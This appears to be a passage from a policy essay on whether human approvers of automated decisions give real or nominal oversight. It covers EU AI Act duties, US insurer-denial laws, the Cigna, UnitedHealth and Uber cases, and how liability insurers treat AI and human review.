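Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Crootof and colleagues found that the 2021 draft mentioned competence, training and authority only in its preamble, which is not binding, so the final Act is a clear improvement on this point. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

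Neither article generally requires someone to approve each output. A deployer can have one person monitor a system and intervene when something looks wrong. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, where at least two trained people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. Even when two people sign off, they may not both have reviewed the match, because each may count on the other to do it.

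These duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most uses on the high-risk list. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A firm that buys a recruitment tool in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged may therefore never have to provide an overseer under the Act.

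One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which developers can follow to be presumed compliant. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one by then, on quality management. Companies still have no official standard explaining what effective oversight involves.

American states have imposed a stricter duty on health insurers. Insurers use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and several states now forbid it to refuse one by itself:

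- In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide medical necessity. She has to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances.
- In Arizona, since July 2026, a medical director must individually review each such denial, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.
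- Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, "wholly or partly".
- Nebraska only prohibits using an algorithm as the "sole basis" for a denial.

Nebraska's wording leaves the same gap as the GDPR's "solely" because an insurer could argue that a doctor's quick signature gives the denial a second basis. California and Arizona close much of this gap by describing what the doctor must consider. But neither state sets a minimum time per case, so an insurer can formally comply while giving the doctor thirty seconds for each denial.

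These laws restrict refusals but generally let software approve treatment alone. They require a doctor where an error would hurt the patient, and they give insurers a small reason to approve doubtful claims, since a refusal takes a doctor's time. The strength of that reason depends on how long the doctor takes. If a refusal saves the insurer $2,000, even an hour of a doctor's time won't discourage it. State insurance laws also don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

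### Presence or quality

The rules differ in what they test, and some don't test the approver at all:

| Rule | What the test looks at | Presence or quality? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the decision is "solely" automated | Presence in the text, quality in the guidelines |
| UK data protection law | Whether human involvement is "meaningful" | Quality, but undefined |
| US exemption for clinical software | Whether the developer intends clinicians to be able to review the basis | Possibility of review |
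| New York City, Local Law 144 | How much weight the output carries | Neither |
| California, automated decisions | Reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority | Quality |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Whether the output affects the outcome | Neither, but review on request has a quality test |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | What task the AI performs | Neither, except for "proper" review of flagged decisions |
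| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | System design; overseer's competence, training, authority and support | Quality |
| Nebraska, insurance denials | Whether an algorithm is the "sole basis" | Presence |
| California and Arizona, insurance denials | Whether a clinician decides, and what she considers | Presence and quality |

Even the quality tests leave out part of what real review needs. Most cover the reviewer's authority, and most cover information or training, but none sets a minimum time for review or addresses how the firm pays its reviewers. None of these rules requires a firm to measure what share of errors its approvers catch. They mostly describe the conditions for a good review, which a firm can document more easily than it can show that anyone catches errors.

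### A recruiter's click

Suppose a large employer gets 10,000 applications a year for jobs in New York, Los Angeles and Milan. Software scores each résumé from 0 to 100 and rejects every candidate below 60. The employer then adds a recruiter, who sees the score and has to click "reject" before the rejection email goes out. She takes six seconds per candidate, so even clicking for all 10,000 would take her less than 17 hours a year.

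In New York, an employer still needs a bias audit if a recruiter clicks to approve each decision but sees only the score, because the employer is still relying on the score alone. It no longer needs the audit if she can also open the résumé, and if it tells her to give the score no more weight than experience and she does so. If she keeps rejecting everyone who scores below 60 and the employer has skipped the audit, it is probably breaking the law, although its written policy will suggest otherwise.

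California's rules would also still apply from January 2027, because the recruiter doesn't analyse anything besides the score. The employer would have to notify applicants and explain the technology to those who ask. It might not have to let them opt out, since the rules make an exception for hiring tools that only assess a person's ability to do the job, work as intended and don't discriminate unlawfully. To avoid the remaining duties, the recruiter would have to understand the score, read the résumé and be free to disagree. At two minutes per candidate, this would take about 333 hours a year, so many employers would find it cheaper to send the notices.

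The software in Milan is high-risk under the AI Act with or without the recruiter. Her involvement can't help its developer claim the exemption, because the software evaluates and profiles candidates. She may even be a liability for the employer, which will need an overseer with competence, training, authority and support when Article 26 begins to apply in December 2027. A recruiter who sees only a number doesn't meet those requirements.

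Colorado would treat the recruiter's click much as the EU does. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that, because the score affects who gets rejected, an employer there would have to give applicants the new notices and let those it rejects correct their data and have a person review the decision. The recruiter who clicked "reject" couldn't provide that review unless she looked at the evidence behind the score.

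## What compliance studies and court cases show

Several groups have tried to find out how employers responded to New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software. They had difficulty because employers with careful recruiters, employers with approvers in name only, and employers that ignore the law can look the same from outside.

### Hiring software in New York City

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for bias audits and candidate notices from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers, fewer than one in 20, and notices from 13.

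An employer that posts no notice might not use software to score candidates, might have decided that its recruiters have enough discretion to put its software outside the law, or might be breaking the law. Employers don't have to tell anyone which is true, so Wright and colleagues couldn't treat a missing notice as a violation. They call this situation "null compliance". Approvers matter only in the second case, and nobody knows how many of the 391 employers it applied to or how well those employers' recruiters read applications.

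Even the published audits may overstate how fair the tools are. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest, and US discrimination cases often use 0.8 as a rough threshold. Employers with worse results may have dropped the tool or concluded that the law didn't cover it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The rules also allow an audit to leave out data from certain periods if the published results disclose it.

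For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had worked with New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system, partly because industry lobbying had narrowed which tools it covered. The lobbying suggests that businesses valued the exemption for tools that leave humans some discretion, but it doesn't show whether their recruiters used that discretion carefully, since businesses would have wanted a narrow law either way.

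New York City has done little to find out which employers are breaking its AI hiring law. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found 17 potential cases at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One company may account for several of these cases, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law.

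In a statement that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the comptroller's office said the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants then don't know that software is screening them, so they have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that those who did complain met an inconsistent process. The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

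Weak enforcement also makes an approver less valuable as a way to avoid the audit. An employer that uses an unaudited tool for 100 days risks up to $149,000 in fines. If the department finds only one violation in 17, the expected fine for an employer it examines is about $8,800. It has examined very few. An employer that doesn't expect to be checked can skip the audit without paying a recruiter to approve the tool's decisions. The low number of audits may therefore be due more to employers who ignore the law than to employers who use approvers to escape it.

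### Rules that assume people can review

Even perfect enforcement of a human review rule would achieve little if the reviewers can't do the job. Ben Green made the first systematic criticism of this kind in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), which surveyed 41 policies. Some forbid solely automated decisions, some require officials to have the discretion to overrule the software, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they can't.

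His second criticism is that when this assumption is wrong, the policy makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable without making it safer. A government agency that might have hesitated to use the algorithm can adopt it because an official will check the results. If the official then misses its errors, the policy also lets the agency and its vendor avoid accountability for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

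Green compared written policies with research on how people use algorithms. He showed that the policies lack a factual basis, but he didn't observe officials at work or measure how often oversight fails in the agencies the policies cover. People may also do better in some jobs than his general conclusion implies, as the staff of the child maltreatment hotline did when the risk score was wrong. Public agencies also have different incentives from firms, since having an approver may give them political cover but doesn't gain them customers.

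Lawmakers continue to write such policies. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

### Doctors at Cigna and UnitedHealth

Lawsuits can reveal much more about how individual approvers work than a search of employers' websites can. The best-known example involves PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna uses to process claims. According to the patients suing Cigna, PxDx picks out treatments that don't match preset criteria, and Cigna's doctors then reject the claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors allegedly rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

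By these figures, 300,000 rejections took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At $200 an hour, that time would have cost Cigna less than seven cents per claim. A doctor who spent ten minutes on a batch of 500 claims would also average 1.2 seconds per claim, so the average doesn't show that doctors looked at each claim for that long.

The figures come from a ProPublica investigation that cited internal documents. Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its May 2025 answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx compares claims with fixed criteria, which makes it much simpler than most current AI, but the doctors had the same role as people who approve an AI system's work.

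Cigna's insurance plans said a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, since the patients themselves said doctors used PxDx to reject claims. It made a similar argument about the California law that lets only licensed clinicians make such refusals.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected both arguments in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. He wrote that Cigna read its plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that this reading conflicted with the plans' plain language, even when he gave Cigna as much benefit of the doubt as the law allows. On the California law, he wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

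Insurers now have reason to worry about very short reviews, even in a state that sets no minimum time. But the judge had to assume at this stage that the patients' account was true, so his ruling didn't establish that Cigna's doctors worked this way. It also gives little guidance about how much review is enough. Another judge might accept a doctor opening the file for 30 seconds, because that is more than pushing a button.

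But the judge ruled that three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, couldn't sue over the use of PxDx. One of Cigna's medical officers had said in a statement to the court that every PxDx rejection produces its own letter and that these three had never received one, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. The judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He let the patients amend their complaint on both points.

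Another large insurer, UnitedHealth, has a subsidiary called naviHealth that uses software, nH Predict, to estimate how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and their families say that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment to deny coverage. Cigna argued that its doctors used software to make the decisions, but UnitedHealth says that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions at all. It called the patients' claim a "faulty premise", according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

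The court dismissed several of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal law overrides them, but it let the patients sue for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case depends largely on whether they did, which the court has not yet decided. As at Cigna, the company's promise of a human decision gave patients a way to sue. A firm that advertises its approvers may therefore owe customers a real review even if no regulation requires one.

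The patients also point to how often UnitedHealth denied care. Senate investigators found that its denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But doctors who reviewed every case under a stricter policy could have produced the same increase, so it doesn't show that doctors stopped reviewing cases. The original complaint also alleges that patients win more than 90% of their appeals. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have better claims than average, so this figure doesn't measure the software's error rate.

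In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether nH Predict's makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions, how much money UnitedHealth expected naviHealth to save, and how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the people who recommended or denied care. UnitedHealth must also produce its internal AI review board's documents about nH Predict, but not the source code, data or medical guidelines behind the software. The patients may therefore learn a good deal about why approvers agreed with nH Predict but less about how often it was wrong.

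The case was still at this stage in the summer of 2026. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected. In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against the patients' claim that they had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). If the patients win on the overpayment claim, UnitedHealth might have to compensate members for the lower value of their insurance, including those whose claims it never denied. The cost of an empty review would then depend more on how many people had bought insurance that promised real review than on the number of harmful errors.

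### What Uber had to prove

The most detailed European court examination of nominal approvers concerns four Uber drivers. Uber had permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud, and they argued that software had made the decision. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated each case, considered facts beyond the software's output, and closed an account only if two employees agreed. As Uber described it, this review was better than most of those covered so far.

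The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of its reviews as evidence of "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. Its judges thought the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers.

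The appeal judges wanted proof that the team had affected the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber hadn't explained how its employees did so, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* notes that Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview before closing the account, which made it plausible that a human had intervened.

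The court found only that Uber hadn't shown that its employees read the cases they approved, so a firm with careful reviewers but poor records could lose in the same way. Still, a team that really investigated fraud should have been able to name some drivers it had cleared. The decision gives firms a reason to keep such records and to talk to the people affected, who may have information the software lacks. But a firm could hold a short interview after it has already decided, and the court's treatment of the fourth driver suggests this might be enough.

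In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for automatically suspending drivers and closing their accounts between 2018 and 2022. The software temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently closed some of their accounts. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

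Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters it had never automated permanent closures and that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also said that in 2021 it had closed only 126 accounts in Europe because of low ratings. A person could have reviewed 126 cases in a few weeks, so if Uber left them to software, it took an enormous risk to save very little money. Uber may have suspended far more accounts for suspected fraud, and it had to act fast in those cases to stop the fraud.

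The authorities' summaries don't list permanent closures for fraud among the violations. Uber had its team review these closures, which were also at issue before the Court of Appeal. The team may have protected Uber from a larger fine, even though the judges had called its reviews symbolic. But the regulator may have left the closures out for other reasons, such as the scope of the complaints it was investigating.

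### When the approver works for the customer

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which one company ran the software and another employed the human approver. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gives lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the bureau to explain its score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

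The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, people would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could have said that the lender decided, and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated. The court was also concerned that companies could get around the restrictions in Article 22 of the GDPR by dividing the process between them.

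The German court that referred the case had said that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show that loan officers were careless, but the Court of Justice didn't need to find that they were. Its test is how much the score influences the result, and a careful loan officer who nearly always agrees with an accurate score may still draw strongly on it. A credit bureau therefore can't rely on an approver at the bank to keep its scores outside Article 22, however well she does her job. Developers of other scoring tools, such as those that rank job applicants, may be in the same position.

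### What the cases can't show

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common nominal approvers are, because people mostly sue when something has gone badly wrong. If one firm in 20 had nominal approvers, and those firms were 50 times as likely as others to be sued over their reviews, almost three-quarters of the lawsuits would involve nominal approvers.

However, many firms with nominal approvers never face a lawsuit. Applicants and patients often don't know software was involved. One of the patients suing Cigna says he learned about PxDx from ProPublica's article, although an earlier rejection letter had mentioned it. Half of the patients in that case apparently sued over a system that hadn't processed their claims, so even people who suspect a nominal approver may be wrong about their own case. The cases that reach court make the typical approver look worse than she is, but they also leave out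 an unknown number of bad approvers.

Studies of ordinary workplaces would help, but much of the writing on human oversight relies on expert opinion. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), for instance, draws on a workshop where advocates, officials, and legal and technical experts discussed AI in public benefits. Such a workshop can identify problems that practitioners recognise, but it can't measure how often approvers catch errors. Official reviews often have a similar weakness. City & State reported in August 2026 that a state audit of New York City's own use of AI had noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which systems they have.

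A firm's motives are even harder to infer. When a firm tells a judge that a doctor made the decision, her presence is useful in court, but the firm may not have employed her for that purpose. Lawyers choose a defence after the lawsuit begins and use whatever facts they have.

Cigna's case supports a stronger inference than the others, if the patients' figures are right. Doctors who never open a file can't catch errors that only the file would reveal, so accuracy is an unlikely reason to have them sign. A much more likely reason is that the company's plans and California law both required a clinician. But that requirement doesn't explain why the reviews were so short. Managers may have wanted to save money, or they may have believed the criteria were so clear that a doctor had nothing to add.

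Internal documents can sometimes show which of these motives a firm had, as the emails at Wells Fargo did. UnitedHealth's documents may also show this if they become public. Without documents, researchers could look at what firms do when a rule changes, as the UK's limits on automated decisions did in February 2026. If British lenders now drop their approvers and similar lenders in the EU keep theirs, the rule was probably an important reason for having them. Better software alone would be less likely to explain the difference, because lenders in both places can buy it.

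## What insurers ask for and what they exclude

When a firm owes damages because an approved action did harm, its liability insurer often pays them. In the model above, this lowers the internalised share. Suppose a firm would pay for half the harm from errors, which makes 2.8 minutes of review worthwhile. If an insurer covers that half for a flat premium, the firm gains nothing from review, a problem economists call moral hazard. Most policies have a deductible, and the premium may rise after a claim, so the firm still has some reason to check, but less than it had without insurance.

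An insurer can restore that reason in several ways. It can ask about human review on the application form and charge less if the answer is good. It can make review a condition of cover. Some insurers do this for payment fraud, paying only if an employee confirmed new bank details by phoning a known number. It can exclude losses from AI output that nobody reviewed. Or it can check after a loss whether anyone reviewed the output, and dispute the claim if nobody did.

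Most of these methods work only if the insurer can tell real review from a signature. In the example, expected claims without an approver are $10 per decision, and the premium is also $10 if the insurer's costs and profit are ignored. Suppose the insurer takes 25% off for any sign-off, or instead gives a discount equal to the claims that the approver prevents:

| Approver | Cost of her time | Claims prevented | Firm's gain with 25% off | Firm's gain with matched discount |
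|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-second click | $0.10 | $0.20 | $2.40 | $0.10 |
| 2.8 minutes of review | $2.77 | $4.00 | −$0.27 | $1.23 |

If the insurer takes 25% off the premium for any sign-off, the firm does best with a nominal approver, and the insurer gives up $2.50 to save 20 cents. An insurer that noticed this would withdraw the discount. A discount between $2.77 and $4 for real review would leave both sides better off.

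### General liability

General liability insurance covers a business that injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Many American insurers use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. For businesses with separate cover for products and completed work, CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from that cover.

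Human review makes no difference under any of these exclusions. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) prints the full wording, which excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI and has no exception for output that a person has checked. Crawford writes in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) that courts usually read "arising out of" broadly and require only some causal connection. Gallagher, an insurance broker, warns in its alert *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. If an engineer approves AI-written safety instructions and a customer is hurt following them, the insurer can probably refuse to pay, however carefully the engineer checked them.

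A firm sued over careless review could counter that the AI exclusions don't cover negligent supervision. ISO issued an assault and battery exclusion at the same time that expressly extends to an employer's negligence in supervising or monitoring the attacker. The AI exclusions have no such clause, and the firm could argue that ISO left it out deliberately. Courts also tend to interpret exclusions narrowly, but the broad phrase "arising out of" counts against the firm. There was still no leading case on these exclusions in July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

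It is also unclear which systems the exclusions cover. ISO defines generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". A chatbot clearly qualifies, but a tool that scores job applicants might not.

Nobody seems to know how many insurers use the exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells insurance for the risks they exclude.

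### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The American insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for three other kinds of policy, which cover claims against directors and officers, claims over professional mistakes, and claims against people who manage benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the exclusion's central phrase, "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The exclusion's definition of AI is wide enough to include scoring tools as well as chatbots.

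The full text of the exclusion appears in *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a lawyer's presentation to underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Several clauses would apply to approvers. One excludes claims over inadequate AI procedures or training, which would include a lawsuit alleging that a firm rushed its reviewers. Another excludes claims that the firm failed to detect content someone else had made with AI, such as a forged invoice that an accountant approved. The exclusion also applies to statements about AI, so directors would have no cover if shareholders sued them for exaggerating the company's human oversight.

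Other insurers use similarly broad language. Policyholder Pulse quotes an exclusion from Hamilton Insurance Group for claims "in any way involving" generative AI.

These exclusions give firms no credit for having an approver, but they may still lead to better review. Without insurance, the firm in the example would again pay for half the harm and want 2.8 minutes of review. The exclusions don't improve review at a firm that would go bankrupt before paying a large claim, and its victims might get very little.

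An approver could matter more under another type of exclusion. According to Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026), insurers have started to exclude claims arising from "autonomous decision-making systems". A firm could argue that a system isn't autonomous if a person approves its decisions. Unless the policy defines the term, even a nominal approver might be enough to support that argument, as one might be under a literal reading of "solely" in the GDPR. But the magazine also reports exclusions for "generative outputs" and "algorithmic processes", and having an approver doesn't change whether a loss arose from either.

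### When a human mistake is easier to insure

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) cover, pays when a lawyer, accountant, architect or other professional does negligent work. A human approver can affect whether a firm has this cover at all. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of the law firm Slaughter and May describe a report on generative AI by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's. By their account, an underwriter may be willing to cover a person's failure to notice a language model's mistake, but not a fault in the firm's own systems or software, which would generally fall under IT or cyber policies.

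Suppose an AI system miscalculates a client's tax. If an accountant approved the calculation, her firm can present the loss to its insurer as an ordinary professional mistake. The insurer can more easily call it a system failure and refuse to pay if the software sent the calculation straight to the client. The accountant's approval may therefore help her firm get paid even if she never looked at the calculation.

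Bassingthwaighte, the risk manager at the legal malpractice insurer ALPS, writes in *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI* that a lawyer who blindly relies on AI may not have provided a "professional service", in which case her policy wouldn't cover the mistake. Deliberately accepting the output unchecked might also trigger the exclusion for intentional acts. Crawford, who represents policyholders, also expects insurers to use the first argument. IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* quotes a similar view, that existing policies will apply where "human oversight, review and protocols are in place".

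Both arguments seem weak if a professional did sign the work. Signing something unread is a common form of negligence, which these policies exist to cover. A partner who signs a junior lawyer's memo without reading it is still practising law, and although she chose to skip the check, she probably didn't intend any harm. Neither Bassingthwaighte nor Crawford cites a court that has accepted either argument. Even so, a law firm that might have to dispute this with its insurer has a reason to keep evidence that someone checked the work.

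Some brokers report AI exclusions that don't apply to supervised work. In *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, a sponsored article on WBOC, the Houston broker Risk Specialty Group says that architects and engineers can often negotiate an exception for AI used under human oversight. It expects AI-drafted specifications to remain covered if a licensed engineer reviews, revises and seals them, but expects disputes over work that passes through "with minimal human review".

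The broker quotes no policy wording, and it sells help with this kind of negotiation. None of the exclusions quoted above has such an exception. The exceptions may well exist, since negotiated terms are usually private, but outsiders can't tell whether they require real review or only a signature. The broker recommends that firms have a two-page internal policy to show underwriters, covering approved tools, verification, disclosure to clients and professional sign-off, which suggests that paperwork matters a lot to insurers. A firm could write this policy without finding out how many errors its engineers catch.

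### Radiologists, agents and other lines of cover

AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that the approver's own malpractice policy remains the main source of cover for AI-assisted radiology, because American law still generally holds the physician responsible. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, had no AI exclusion in October 2025. Its chief operating officer, Deepika Srivastava, told Medical Economics (2025) that the company would still defend a physician if AI had played a role in a claim, and would potentially pay the damages.

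She said that some other insurers were adding special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, and that these terms may distinguish FDA-approved tools from experimental ones. That distinction depends on the software, not on how closely the radiologist looks at the scan. A radiologist who reads a scan carelessly is more likely to lose a lawsuit, but not obviously more likely to lose her cover. Her policy excludes software that works without a clinician, which needs separate cover.

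Cyber insurance is the most stable source of cover for AI-related losses for now, according to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*. Many insurers treat AI as a new way to cause familiar losses, such as data breaches and fraud. Having an approver could conceivably make a claim harder to win. Cyber policies often cover unauthorised access to a computer system, so if an attacker tricks an agent into deleting files and an employee clicks "approve", the insurer might argue that the firm authorised the deletion. The firm would reply that the employee didn't understand what she was approving. That might persuade a court, but it would also be evidence that her approval was nominal.

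Fenwick also points out that coverage often depends more on the kind of lawsuit than on the technology. If an AI hiring tool discriminates, the claim may fall under employment practices insurance, whether or not a recruiter approved the decision and even if the tool came from a vendor.

### Insurance designed for AI

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI losses. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 threats, such as invented facts, biased decisions and hijacked agents, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations, with AI models helping to find sources. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 combinations:

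| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to cover the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |

The figures describe what insurers state publicly and don't predict which claims they would pay. If an insurer's product page mentioned "hallucination", for example, the coders counted that threat as covered without seeing the contract. Leung and colleagues therefore treat the share of claimed cover as an upper limit. They also counted exclusions cautiously, listing only three threats as excluded by the ISO forms, although they say a broad reading would exclude many more.

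Leung and colleagues conclude that the market is sorting AI risk by type of threat. Their method couldn't show whether insurers sort it by human review, because they didn't record whether each product treats reviewed and unreviewed output differently. If an insurer covered an agent's mistakes only when a person approved its payments, their table wouldn't show that condition.

The new products differ in how closely the insurer examines its customers. Big "I" reports that Testudo's policy doesn't involve "invasive, time-consuming audits". The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. An insurer that skips audits can sell policies more cheaply and quickly, but it has to rely largely on what the customer tells it about human review.

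### What underwriters ask about approvers

Underwriters, who decide whether to insure a firm and at what price, have begun to ask about approvers. Hopkins suggests that application forms ask who will check the AI's output and what their qualifications are. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* suggests asking law firms whether they have protocols for humans to review *all* AI-generated legal work. Francis-Pike and colleagues report that some underwriters already request evidence about "human-in-the-loop protocols". A firm with nominal approvers could answer all of these questions satisfactorily, since it can employ qualified people and have a protocol without giving anyone time to read the AI's output.

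Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose more revealing questions in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They suggest that an underwriter find out whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, and how much human oversight it has. The firm should also describe how its agents hand cases over to people, "ideally including override rates and correction acceptance". Correction acceptance presumably means how often the firm adopts a reviewer's corrections, which would show whether supervisors routinely restore the software's answer.

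An override rate proves little by itself, but an insurer could combine it with another of their proposals, which is to test how often a firm's AI makes mistakes under realistic conditions. If the AI makes errors in 1% of test cases and the firm's approvers reject 0.05% of outputs, they catch only 5% of the errors even if every rejection is correct. The calculation requires test cases that resemble the real ones, and a firm could evade it by telling approvers to reject more outputs at random. But it would identify many nominal approvers without anyone watching them work.

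Trout and colleagues criticise questionnaires as "slow, rigid, and binary". A questionnaire describes the firm on one day of the year, while its AI may change every month. Firms also often give wrong answers, either because they misunderstood the question or because they want cheaper insurance. Trout and colleagues suggest replacements such as standard benchmarks, attempts to break the system, and deliberate faults that show whether the rest of the system keeps them from spreading. These mainly test the software, though an insurer could use deliberate faults to test approvers too.

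Trout and colleagues contrast two surveys to show that underwriters are too relaxed. Nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The original underwriter survey, by the Lloyd's Market Association, shows even more confidence. Underwriters rated risk management as adequate in most cases in 45% of responses, adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss in another 37%, and inadequate in only 18%.

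But the two surveys covered different things. The Lloyd's survey, conducted in mid-2025, covered many kinds of AI, including self-driving cars, and a firm can manage a simple drafting tool well without having a mature policy on agents. The survey is also better evidence that underwriters lack information than that their customers are careless. The Lloyd's Market Association reports that insurers collect little data on how customers use AI. On mistakes in professional advice, 89% of respondents considered customers' risk management adequate, though a third didn't know whether customers tested their AI adequately. The association received 144 responses, with at most 19 for any one scenario.

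Some of the authors have a commercial interest in closer inspection. Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which sells insurance for agents and maintains a standard that requires regular testing. The report discloses that three authors work there, although its title page lists four. Other authors work for insurers, brokers and AI developers. The report's criticism of questionnaires is still plausible, but AIUC would benefit if insurers accepted it.

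### Do premiums fall when a human approves?

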